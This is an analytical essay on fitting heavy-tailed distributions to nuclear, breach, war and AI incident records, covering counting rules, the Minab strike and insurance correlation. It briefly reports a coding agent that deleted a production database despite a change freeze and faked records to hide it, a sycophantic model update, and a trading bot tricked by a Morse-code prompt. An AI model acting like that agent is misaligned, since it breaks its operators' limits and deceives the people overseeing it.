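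Changes in incident counts can also reflect changes in exposure. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which used an earlier dataset, found an average of 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. The number of reactors was growing quickly, so the higher counts after 1979 don't by themselves show that the industry became more dangerous. Wheatley and colleagues divided accidents by operating reactors and found that the rate fell from the 1970s, dropped further after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year per reactor.

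They also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events larger than the fitted tail predicts because an additional mechanism amplified them. In a reactor, that mechanism could be a chain of failures that operators can no longer control. The best evidence comes from radiation releases, measured on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Most releases fit a power law up to about magnitude 5, but four accidents (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union) cluster between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest accidents fits significantly better than a single power law (p = 0.04).

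That result is based on only 15 releases, four of them in the suspected group. The evidence from costs is weaker, with p-values around 0.1, and the largest costs lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) nevertheless concludes from both measures that the largest accidents are dragon kings. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents underestimates the risk. Wheatley and colleagues allowed for this by using a heavier tail above $1.1 billion, which roughly doubles the chance that an accident costs as much as Fukushima.

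Their model gave a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one as costly as Chernobyl within 27, and one as costly as Fukushima within 50. The first period ended in 2025 without such an accident, but this is only weak evidence against the model, because the outcome was just twice as likely under a rival model that gave such an accident no chance. The other two periods end in 2042 and 2065.

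Revisions to the data have changed the estimates more than the quiet decade has. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, used 216 events instead of 174 and raised the estimated time for a 50 percent chance of a Fukushima-sized loss from 50 years to between 60 and 150. A later study, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, gets more data by including accident precursors, events that could have led to an accident but didn't. It also finds a power law with a separate group of dragon kings at the top.

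Official severity grades would have been a poor substitute for costs. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each grade is meant to represent roughly ten times as much radiation as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues found that cost rose only about 2.7 times per grade, and that Fukushima would need a grade between 10 and 11 to fit the pattern. Only about 40 percent of the accidents had a grade.

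### Data breaches

Early work on data breaches also found a very heavy tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) covers thefts and losses of personal records between 2000 and 2008 and measures severity by the number of people affected. Its fit corresponds to an α of 1.7 ± 0.1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The number of breaches grew rapidly until mid-2006 and then steadied, but the shape of the tail stayed much the same.

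A later forecast of the largest possible data breach failed within about two years. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, used data up to 2015 and found that the tail was becoming heavier, with α falling from 1.57 in 2007 to 1.37 in 2015. They also estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and would grow to about 300 million over five years. In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed the theft of data from 500 million accounts. That December it disclosed another theft, from one billion accounts, and in 2017 it raised the second figure to three billion, ten times the forecast five-year maximum.

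The thefts had taken place in 2013 and 2014, so the largest breach of the period was missing from the record only because nobody had reported it yet. The forecasters were broadly right about the tail but set the upper limit too close to the largest breach they knew of. A few companies had also come to hold accounts for a large share of the world's internet users, which made much larger breaches possible than in the early 2000s.

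Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found a lighter tail in similar data. They fitted a log-normal to a decade of American breaches and found no increase in their size or frequency. They argued that a stable heavy-tailed process would occasionally produce breaches like the ones that made headlines. This is a useful warning against seeing a trend in a few giant events, but their data also lacked the Yahoo thefts.

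The number of records stolen in a breach is also a poor guide to the money lost. Yahoo's breaches led Verizon to cut $350 million from the price it paid for the company's internet business. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, mainly by stopping production. A tail fitted to stolen records would miss almost all of the losses from stopped production.

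### Wars between states

No war since 1945 has been anywhere near as deadly as the Second World War. Some scholars, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, see this "long peace" as part of a lasting decline in violence. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He used battle deaths from 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and the fitted tail had an α of 1.53 ± 0.07 above about 7,000 deaths.

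Clauset simulated histories in which wars started at a constant average rate and their sizes followed a fixed distribution. Both the extreme violence of 1914–1945 and the calm afterwards were fairly common in these histories. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

A rough calculation shows why it takes so long to detect a change in the risk of very large wars. With Clauset's α, about 1 in 61 wars above the threshold would kill at least as many soldiers as the Second World War, around 16.6 million. About half of the 95 wars were above the threshold, so a war that large would happen a little less than once every two centuries. If the risk has not changed, the chance of going 80 years without one is about 70 percent. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance would be about 84 percent, which is only 1.2 times as high, so the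 peace so far is weak evidence for a halved risk.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their data on two thousand years of wars and mass killings. They found no trend in the time between large conflicts and argued that the record doesn't support claims of declining violence. Their result and Clauset's don't show that the risk is unchanged. Nuclear weapons may have made large wars rarer but potentially much deadlier, and neither record contains a nuclear war from which to estimate the new tail.

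Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war that has killed well over 100,000 soldiers. It showed that large wars between European states can still happen, but wars of that size are common enough in Clauset's data that one more is weak evidence about the chance of a world war.

*Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) tested nearly the same wars as Clauset but did find a change. It looked for the date when the distribution of battle deaths most likely shifted, and found evidence that wars became less deadly around 1950. It modelled wars of all sizes, while Clauset's test concentrated on the large ones. The two results are compatible because a few decades contain enough ordinary wars to reveal a change in typical size, but too few giant ones to reveal a change in the tail. A fall in typical size may not mean a thinner tail, since in the nuclear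 record the typical accident became cheaper after 1980 while the tail became heavier.

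## Building a severity series from AI incident records

The lists of attacks, accidents and wars in the previous sections give each event a date and a measured harm. An analyst who wants a similar list for AI has to assemble it from collections of records kept for other purposes. Three of these collections are large and public.

Editors at the non-profit AI Incident Database read news reports and public submissions, and write an entry for each incident they accept. By the end of July 2026, the entry numbers had reached 1618. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect articles from news outlets around the world, group them into events and classify each event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the harm in each incident from the AI Incident Database's reports, so it lacks any incidents the database's editors missed.

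### What gets into the records

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor guide to how often AI does harm. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), an editor there, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters among them "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". Atherton gives the example of Kosovo, where reports of AI-generated videos around an election prompted the editor to search the local news and work backwards in time. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence.

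Entries also appear long after the events. By the database's dates, only about 56 of the 148 incidents happened in those three months, and a few go back to 2020. A chart of new entries by month would mostly show when the editors added them. The entries also don't record how much people were using the systems involved, so they provide no measure of exposure.

This kind of selection should matter less for a list of large death tolls, since reporters rarely overlook a disaster that kills a hundred people. But they can miss an AI system's role in it, or suspect AI when it had no role. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares three US strikes that killed civilians by mistake: at least 42 at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, 10 in Afghanistan in 2021, and at least 175 at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Crootof thinks the Minab strike led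 to speculation about AI because it came days after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Without that dispute, the strike might not have been recorded as an AI incident.

Deaths are rare in the database. Of the 148 new titles, about seven describe a death to which AI allegedly contributed. Roughly eight people died in six of those incidents, which include two suicides and a shooting at Florida State University. The seventh, the Minab strike, accounts for about 95 percent of the deaths in the batch.

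### The 737 MAX crashes

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false sensor readings caused an automatic control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The description of *Incident 3* in the AI Incident Database gives only 189 deaths, the toll of the first crash, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The second crash, which killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, is listed further down the page as an unreviewed "variant", the database's term for a similar case filed under an existing entry. An analyst who collected tolls only from the descriptions would miss 45 percent of the deaths from the two crashes.

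The OECD monitor has the opposite problem. Its entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* gives the full death toll of 346 but treats the two crashes as one event. A severity series needs to list them separately, with 189 and 157 deaths. They are still not independent, because the same fault caused both.

Whether MCAS was AI is also debatable. A note in the AI Incident Database says it is unclear whether the system used machine learning or just "sophisticated rules". The OECD monitor counts MCAS because it made automated decisions from sensor data, but that definition would include much older systems. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew shot the plane down. The 290 deaths exceeded the toll of either 737 MAX crash. Crootof attributes the mistake mainly to automation bias, people's tendency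 to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Anyone who counts MCAS as AI should probably count the Vincennes's system too.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists at least 150 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

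Other counts range from about 120 to 180. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165. The estimate of 120 in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers only the children, so it does not really conflict with the higher counts.

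The OECD monitor lists the strike at least three times:

- OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* gives 165–180 deaths and attributes the error to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude".
- OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* gives over 175 deaths and attributes them partly to recommendations from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme.
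- OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* gives around 120 children and names Claude, while noting that its exact use is uncertain.

Adding up the three would give at least 460 deaths, nearly three times the UN mission's count.

The monitor also misclassifies the listing with 165–180 deaths as a "hazard", meaning an event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The error seems to come from the automatic grouping of articles. The listing combines six Italian articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the monitor's notes mention the fatal strike for only one. The explanation for the whole listing is copied from the note on one of the other five. An analyst who kept only "incidents" would drop this listing for the wrong reason, because its label implies that no harm has occurred yet.

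### Did AI cause the strike?

The US military selected many of its targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Claude scans and summarises documents for it.

In March 2026, officials mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The newspaper also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and that Claude does not directly create targets.

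*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of that view. The site was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and they had failed to notice that a school now stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search would have found the school. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst did notice the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders.

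Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American news reports from September 19, Pentagon investigators found that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the strike.

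The UN mission's report of September 2026, the latest official finding made public, concludes that the school was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile but does not establish how much AI contributed to the choice of target. The White House rejected the report. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by October 23, and EconoTimes describes AI's role as unresolved.

The accounts from March and the autumn can be reconciled if outdated intelligence marked the school as a military site, Maven passed the error on as a recommendation, and people who trusted it did not check again. In that case, AI contributed to the strike but was not the main cause. However, the evidence for AI's part comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry, so its publication could change this conclusion.

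The classification in the AI Incident Database is less careful. A machine-made label from the MIT taxonomy lists "AI" as the main cause, but the entry is based on only two news reports, and one is a Guardian article arguing that AI was wrongly blamed.

### Three counting rules

The choice of events matters even more here than it did for US terrorism deaths. The table applies three rules to four events with at least 100 deaths:

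- **AI mentioned:** a record lists the event as an AI incident.
- **AI contributed:** investigators, or sources close to them, describe an automated system as one of the causes of the deaths.
- **AI the main cause:** an official investigation, or the evidence as a whole, points to the system's behaviour as the main cause.

One of the four events is the February 2023 earthquake in southern Turkey, which killed about 53,500 people in that country. Incident 1546 in the AI Incident Database concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

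| Event | Deaths | AI mentioned | AI contributed | AI the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Turkey, 2023 | 53,500 | Yes | No | No |
| Lion Air 737 MAX crash, 2018 | 189 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, 2019 | 157 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School strike, Minab, 2026 | 157 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total deaths** | | **54,003** | **503** | **346** |
| **Largest event's share** | | **99%** | **38%** | **55%** |
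| **Largest share if the 737 MAX crashes count as one event** | | **99%** | **69%** | **100%** |

This table lists only examples. It leaves out entries that combine many events, such as the database's Incident 5, which covers 144 deaths connected with robotic surgery over 14 years. It also leaves out Israel's reported use of AI to identify targets in Gaza, because a severity series would need a toll for each strike and evidence of AI's role in it.

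The earthquake shows why "AI mentioned" is a bad rule for estimating harm. Better alerts might have saved some people, but it would be wrong to attribute all 53,500 deaths to a phone warning system. The right figure is the number of people a working alert would have saved, which is unknown. The same difficulty affects Minab. If AI had only failed to flag outdated intelligence, the strike would resemble the earthquake, a disaster that software failed to prevent. Bloomberg's account puts it in a different group because Maven also recommended the target.

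The strictest rule is almost as unstable. Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by a false sensor reading, most probably caused the second crash, and that the first had similar causes. Both crashes therefore count if MCAS was AI. If it was only a set of conventional rules, neither counts in any of the three columns, and the last column is empty. An analyst who accepted the machine-made label for Minab would instead get 503 deaths under the strictest rule.

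The disagreement about the Minab toll matters much less. Counting 120 deaths instead of 157 raises the largest event's share under the "AI contributed" rule only to 41 percent, and counting 180 lowers it only to 36 percent. An analyst should therefore spend more time deciding whether an event belongs in the series than determining its exact toll.

The choice of rule also affects the fitted tail. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the maximum-likelihood formula for α gives 1.5 ± 0.3 when AI only has to be mentioned and 2.9 ± 1.1 when it must have contributed. The mean is infinite for the first value and finite for the second. The comparison shows how much the fit can depend on one doubtful entry, but three or four events are far too few for a reliable estimate. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend at least 50.

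Adding smaller incidents would require a much lower threshold. The six other deadly incidents in the database's summer batch appear to have killed one or two people each, based on their titles and news reports. Including them would mean fitting one curve to suicides, shootings, a car crash, air disasters and a missile strike.

### The Binance theft

Financial losses depend even more on one event. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool.

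Eight titles in the AI Incident Database's summer batch give an amount of money. These amounts total about $78 million, of which $75 million is the proceeds of scam networks that used a single platform. If the Binance theft were added, it would account for 99 percent of the new total.

Whether to add the Binance loss to the series depends on what the AI tool contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. But a single step can be essential. AI may have added almost nothing to the loss if the thieves could have got in without the tool, but otherwise the whole $6.3 billion depended on it.

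The strictest rule would exclude the theft, because the hackers planned it and people carried out most of the steps. It would also exclude most of the $78 million, because scammers used AI to help with their own frauds. In the clearest remaining case, a trading bot linked to the AI model Grok transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user sent it a prompt in Morse code. The total for the same nine events would then be about 1/30,000 of the total under the loosest rule.

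### The MIT severity grades

The MIT tracker grades the severity of every incident, not just those with a known toll. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a copy of the tracker from June 10, 2026, with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three grades from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. One grade is for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the description. That makes 30 grades per incident and 44,940 in total.

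For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have grade 1, the lowest positive grade, and 10 have grade 5. Grade 1 often seems to mean little or no harm. The Lion Air crash, for example, has grade 1 for malicious content and for inferred privacy harm, though it is hard to see how a plane crash caused either. If most of the 1,166 incidents caused no financial loss, they can't be used to fit the lower part of a distribution of losses.

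The top of the scale is just as difficult to use. The Lion Air crash, with 189 deaths, has a direct physical grade of 4, so grade 5 might begin at 200 deaths or at 2,000. Grade 5 also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a million people would get the same grade as one that barely qualified. As with the verbal grades in the section on fitting, estimating α requires knowing how much harm each grade represents.

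Giudici and colleagues recognise that the distances between grades are unknown, and they chose methods that don't require them. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each grade from 1 to 5 and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the grades. Their measure extends the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With only one set of grades per incident, the ordinary index would be

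$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{a}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_i-a_j|$$

where n is the number of grades (five), a_i is the number of incidents at grade i, and ā is the average number of incidents per grade. G is 0 if every grade has the same number of incidents, and 0.8 if all the incidents have the same grade.

This does not test for a heavy tail in harm, because the formula uses the number of incidents at each grade but never the grade itself. Swapping the labels on any two grades would not change G. For example, G would be 0.8 whether every incident had grade 1 or every incident had grade 5.

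Environmental harm scores highest on Giudici and colleagues' main index, at 0.4612, followed by damage to infrastructure. If every incident had the same grade for direct, indirect and inferred harm, that index would be 0.8/√3, about 0.4619. So environmental harm scores highest because nearly all the incidents have the same grade, evidently 1. On a separate measure, which rises as more incidents receive high grades, environmental harm comes last. Malicious content comes first on that measure for direct harm, but last on the concentration index.

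Giudici and colleagues say that a high score does not by itself indicate greater severity or more people affected, but they suggest that the highest-scoring categories may deserve closer attention when governments or companies set priorities. That suggestion is hard to defend for environmental harm, because almost every incident in that category gets the lowest grade, which would normally make it a low priority. The category might still deserve attention if rare environmental disasters could be very large, but the index contains no evidence about that.

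An analyst looking for a heavy tail would have to replace the counts in the formula with each incident's harm, in deaths or dollars. The index would then measure how concentrated the harm is in a few incidents. A high value would not show that the distribution is a power law, since a log-normal distribution can be just as unequal.

### Reports that the law now requires

New laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents to governments, which could reduce the dependence on news. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, which are the models trained with the most computing power. The European Union's AI Act requires incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models and, separately, for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

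| Law | Harm that triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or certain kinds of deception by a model, even without harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay |
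| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

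These conditions exclude most of the events discussed above. MCAS was not a frontier model, and the EU regulates airliner safety under separate aviation law. The Minab strike killed more than 50 people, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. The Binance theft was more than six times California's dollar threshold, but whether it would count depends on what the AI tool did, which is disputed, and on whether the tool ran on a frontier model.

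The EU's threshold is more useful for fitting a tail because one death is enough to require a report, whereas many reports under California's SB 53 would require at least 50 deaths or injuries. A series that starts so high would take decades to collect 50 events, unless AI disasters became common. SB 53 also covers smaller harms when a developer loses control of a model, but it would not normally cover a shooting that a chatbot helped plan.

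Researchers outside government may not see the reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's emergency services office will publish only anonymised, combined information in annual summaries starting in 2027. The EU's Act requires authorities to protect companies' confidential information and does not oblige them to publish each incident. A yearly count of reports would help show whether incidents are becoming more frequent, but fitting a tail requires the number of deaths or the size of the loss in each incident.

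## Which assumptions carry over from terrorism to AI

Clauset and Woodard's method could turn a good list of AI incidents and their death tolls into a probability of catastrophe (an event that kills at least 10,000 people) only if five conditions hold. The same process must produce both small and large events, and it must not change over time. Events must not affect one another. The list must include every event above the method's threshold for inclusion. The people who try to prevent such events must keep responding as they did before. Terrorism meets these conditions roughly at best, and AI as a whole does worse.

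### One process for small and large events

Clauset and Woodard treat terrorism as a single worldwide process. Their evidence is that the power-law pattern persisted as suicide attacks became more frequent and many terrorist organisations disappeared, and that it doesn't seem to depend on a group's size, age or experience. It is also physically plausible that small and large attacks come from the same process, since the same truck bomb can kill nobody or several hundred people depending on where it explodes.

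Even for terrorism, small attacks can be a poor guide to large ones. In OECD countries, the tail above 10 deaths falls off more slowly than the pattern among smaller attacks would suggest. When the algorithm set the threshold for the OECD data, it gave the upper tail very little weight, so it put the chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York at 3 percent instead of 23. The results also depend on how terrorism is defined. The Global Terrorism Database includes some genocidal and criminal killings, such as a 1994 massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda. The best fit to its data has an α of 2.9 above 39 deaths, compared with 2.4 above 10 deaths in the database that Clauset and Woodard mainly used.

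AI incident records combine events that have much less in common than terrorism records do. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They used 14 categories for what went wrong and 41 for the resulting harm. Most of the incidents came from how people used the systems, and most harmed someone other than the user. They cite an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, which found that the victim was usually the person using the system. The typical AI incident therefore depends on which technology the record covers.

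Deepfake fraud, robotaxi crashes and deaths linked to chatbots each have their own limit on severity. A fraudster can take only the money the victim controls. An ordinary crash endangers the people in or near a few vehicles, and a chatbot that encourages violence endangers its user and the people that user can reach.

An engineered pandemic has no comparable limit, because each infected person can infect others. For AI to contribute to one, somebody must want to release a pathogen and be able to make it, and the AI's help must make a difference. Fraud and crash statistics don't show how often these conditions occur together. Loss of control requires a system that acts against its operators' wishes and can resist correction, and those statistics don't measure that either.

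Some small incidents are still useful evidence about individual steps toward a catastrophe, such as an AI agent breaking an instruction and hiding the result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. A trick that gets a chatbot to help with fraud might also get it to help with a pathogen. The rate at which safeguards fail may therefore carry over from small harms to large ones, although the distribution of damage doesn't.

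### How a good fit can miss a catastrophe

An invented example shows how badly the extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose AI systems cause 20 deadly incidents a year, with death tolls that follow a power law with α = 3, starting at one death. Suppose also that a separate process causes one catastrophe every 200 years on average. A ten-year record would contain about 200 ordinary incidents and have a 95 percent chance (e^−0.05) of containing no catastrophe.

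An analyst with that record would estimate α at about 3, with a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14. The fit would usually pass the goodness-of-fit test, since the ordinary incidents really do follow a power law. The extrapolated chance of a catastrophe in one year would be

$$20 \times 10{,}000^{-2} = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

| | Chance of a catastrophe in one year |
|---|---|
| Extrapolated with α = 3 | 1 in 5 million |
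| Extrapolated with α two standard errors lower | 1 in 380,000 |
| True chance | 1 in 200 |

The true chance is 25,000 times the estimate and far outside the margin of error. Recording ten times as many ordinary incidents would narrow that margin without correcting the estimate. If a catastrophe killed 100,000 people on average, the separate process would cause 500 expected deaths a year and ordinary incidents would cause 40. Over 90 percent of the expected harm would then come from a process with no entries in the record.

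The record would most likely look the same whether or not the separate process exists. If it doesn't, the extrapolation is right, or too high if something limits the size of ordinary incidents. The usual danger is that the estimate is too low, but we can't tell from the ordinary incidents whether it is.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

The main change in terrorism over the period that Clauset and Woodard studied was a steep rise in the number of attacks. The share of attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8 percent, or about 7 percent outside Iraq and Afghanistan, so their forecast varied only the number of attacks.

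*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) makes the best attempt to measure how often AI incidents occur relative to use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, built two indices for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending.

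Over the two years, incidents rose nearly fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series.

It is believable that incidents fell relative to AI use, but the size of the fall is doubtful. The indices have only three yearly points, and the incident index counts banned accounts alongside actual harms. News coverage may also miss more incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. The combined indices imply a fall of more than 50 percent a year. OpenAI may have become better at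 detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, saying that false claims by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A growing number of families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

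These are examples rather than a dataset of losses, and the largest loss in a record tends to grow with the number of incidents. With α = 2.4, four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss 2.7 times as big even if the tail did not change. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much larger than that, but its size depends on starting with the Air Canada case. If the 737 MAX's control system counts as AI, the crashes that had killed 346 people by 2019 were an earlier and far larger loss.

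A fairly small change in the tail could cancel the benefit of less frequent incidents. Lowering α from 2.4 to 2.1 makes an incident about five times as likely to reach 275 times the threshold, which is the New York attack's death toll divided by the threshold of 10 deaths. That would offset an 80 percent fall in incidents per use. An analyst comparing two records with 100 tail events each could easily miss a change of 0.3 in α. The number of uses has also grown, so the yearly chance of a very large loss could rise even if each use became safer.

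The technology also changes faster than a useful record can accumulate. According to the same paper, the length of tasks that coding agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, tasks at the end of a three-year record would be about 500 times as long as those at the start. If greater capability raises the possible damage, old incidents understate the risk. The method can also overestimate the probability of a large event, since Clauset and Woodard note that large events may become rarer faster than small ones.

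### One flaw, many victims

Terrorist attacks are not fully independent, but a bombing in one country rarely causes bombings in another. Copies of an AI model are much more closely connected. Thousands of companies build products that send requests to the same provider's model, so a flawed update may affect all of those products on the same day.

Three providers account for more than 80 percent of business use of such models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable and reversed the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic. Sycophancy can include reinforcing users' delusions.

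A simple calculation shows why insurers fear this. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 2 percent chance of making a full claim in a given year, the expected cost is $20 million. If the claims are independent, fewer than one year in 200 will cost more than $32 million.

Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a model that all of them use, with a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that hits every firm. The expected cost is still about $20 million, but one year in 100 costs $1 billion. An insurer required to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, a common regulatory standard, would need to hold about 30 times as much money.

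Selling more policies doesn't solve this problem if the new customers use the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that adding customers may then increase the possible catastrophic loss faster than it increases premiums. Insurers currently protect themselves by refusing to cover large outages at model providers and limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars.

Losses can also coincide for other reasons. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing services that AI agents run on. A single court ruling could make many AI companies liable at once. Agents may spread harmful instructions to each other, or react to each other in a self-reinforcing loop, as trading algorithms have done in flash crashes.

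Some of this danger is still hypothetical, since researchers have demonstrated instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent but no such attack has caused a major loss. Most application developers keep a second provider ready, each provider runs several kinds of model, and companies often fix flaws quickly. A second provider helps during an outage, but it can't undo harm that a faulty model causes before anyone notices.

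A shared flaw makes the calculated margin of error for a tail estimate too narrow, as clustered attacks do. The tail also looks light if the compiler lists the losses as 1,000 losses of $1 million, but heavy if the compiler lists them as one loss of $1 billion. The combined entry is the right one for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### Missing events and changing defences

Compilers of terrorism databases are unlikely to overlook an attack that kills 10 people, although they may disagree about whether it was terrorism. With AI, it is often hard to establish whether the system contributed to the harm (see the previous section). Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet. Li and colleagues add that databases of single events leave out harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage.

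The direction of the bias depends on the size of the missing incidents. If the records omit smaller incidents above the threshold, the tail looks too heavy, but if investigators fail to recognise AI's part in a few large disasters, the tail looks too light. Slow harms are a separate problem, because a distribution of event sizes can't include damage that doesn't come from a distinct event.

The terrorism estimates are based on the assumption that prevention stays steady, but with AI, the capabilities of both attackers and defenders can change within months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their software. The range of possible attacks had changed without any accident or malfunction.

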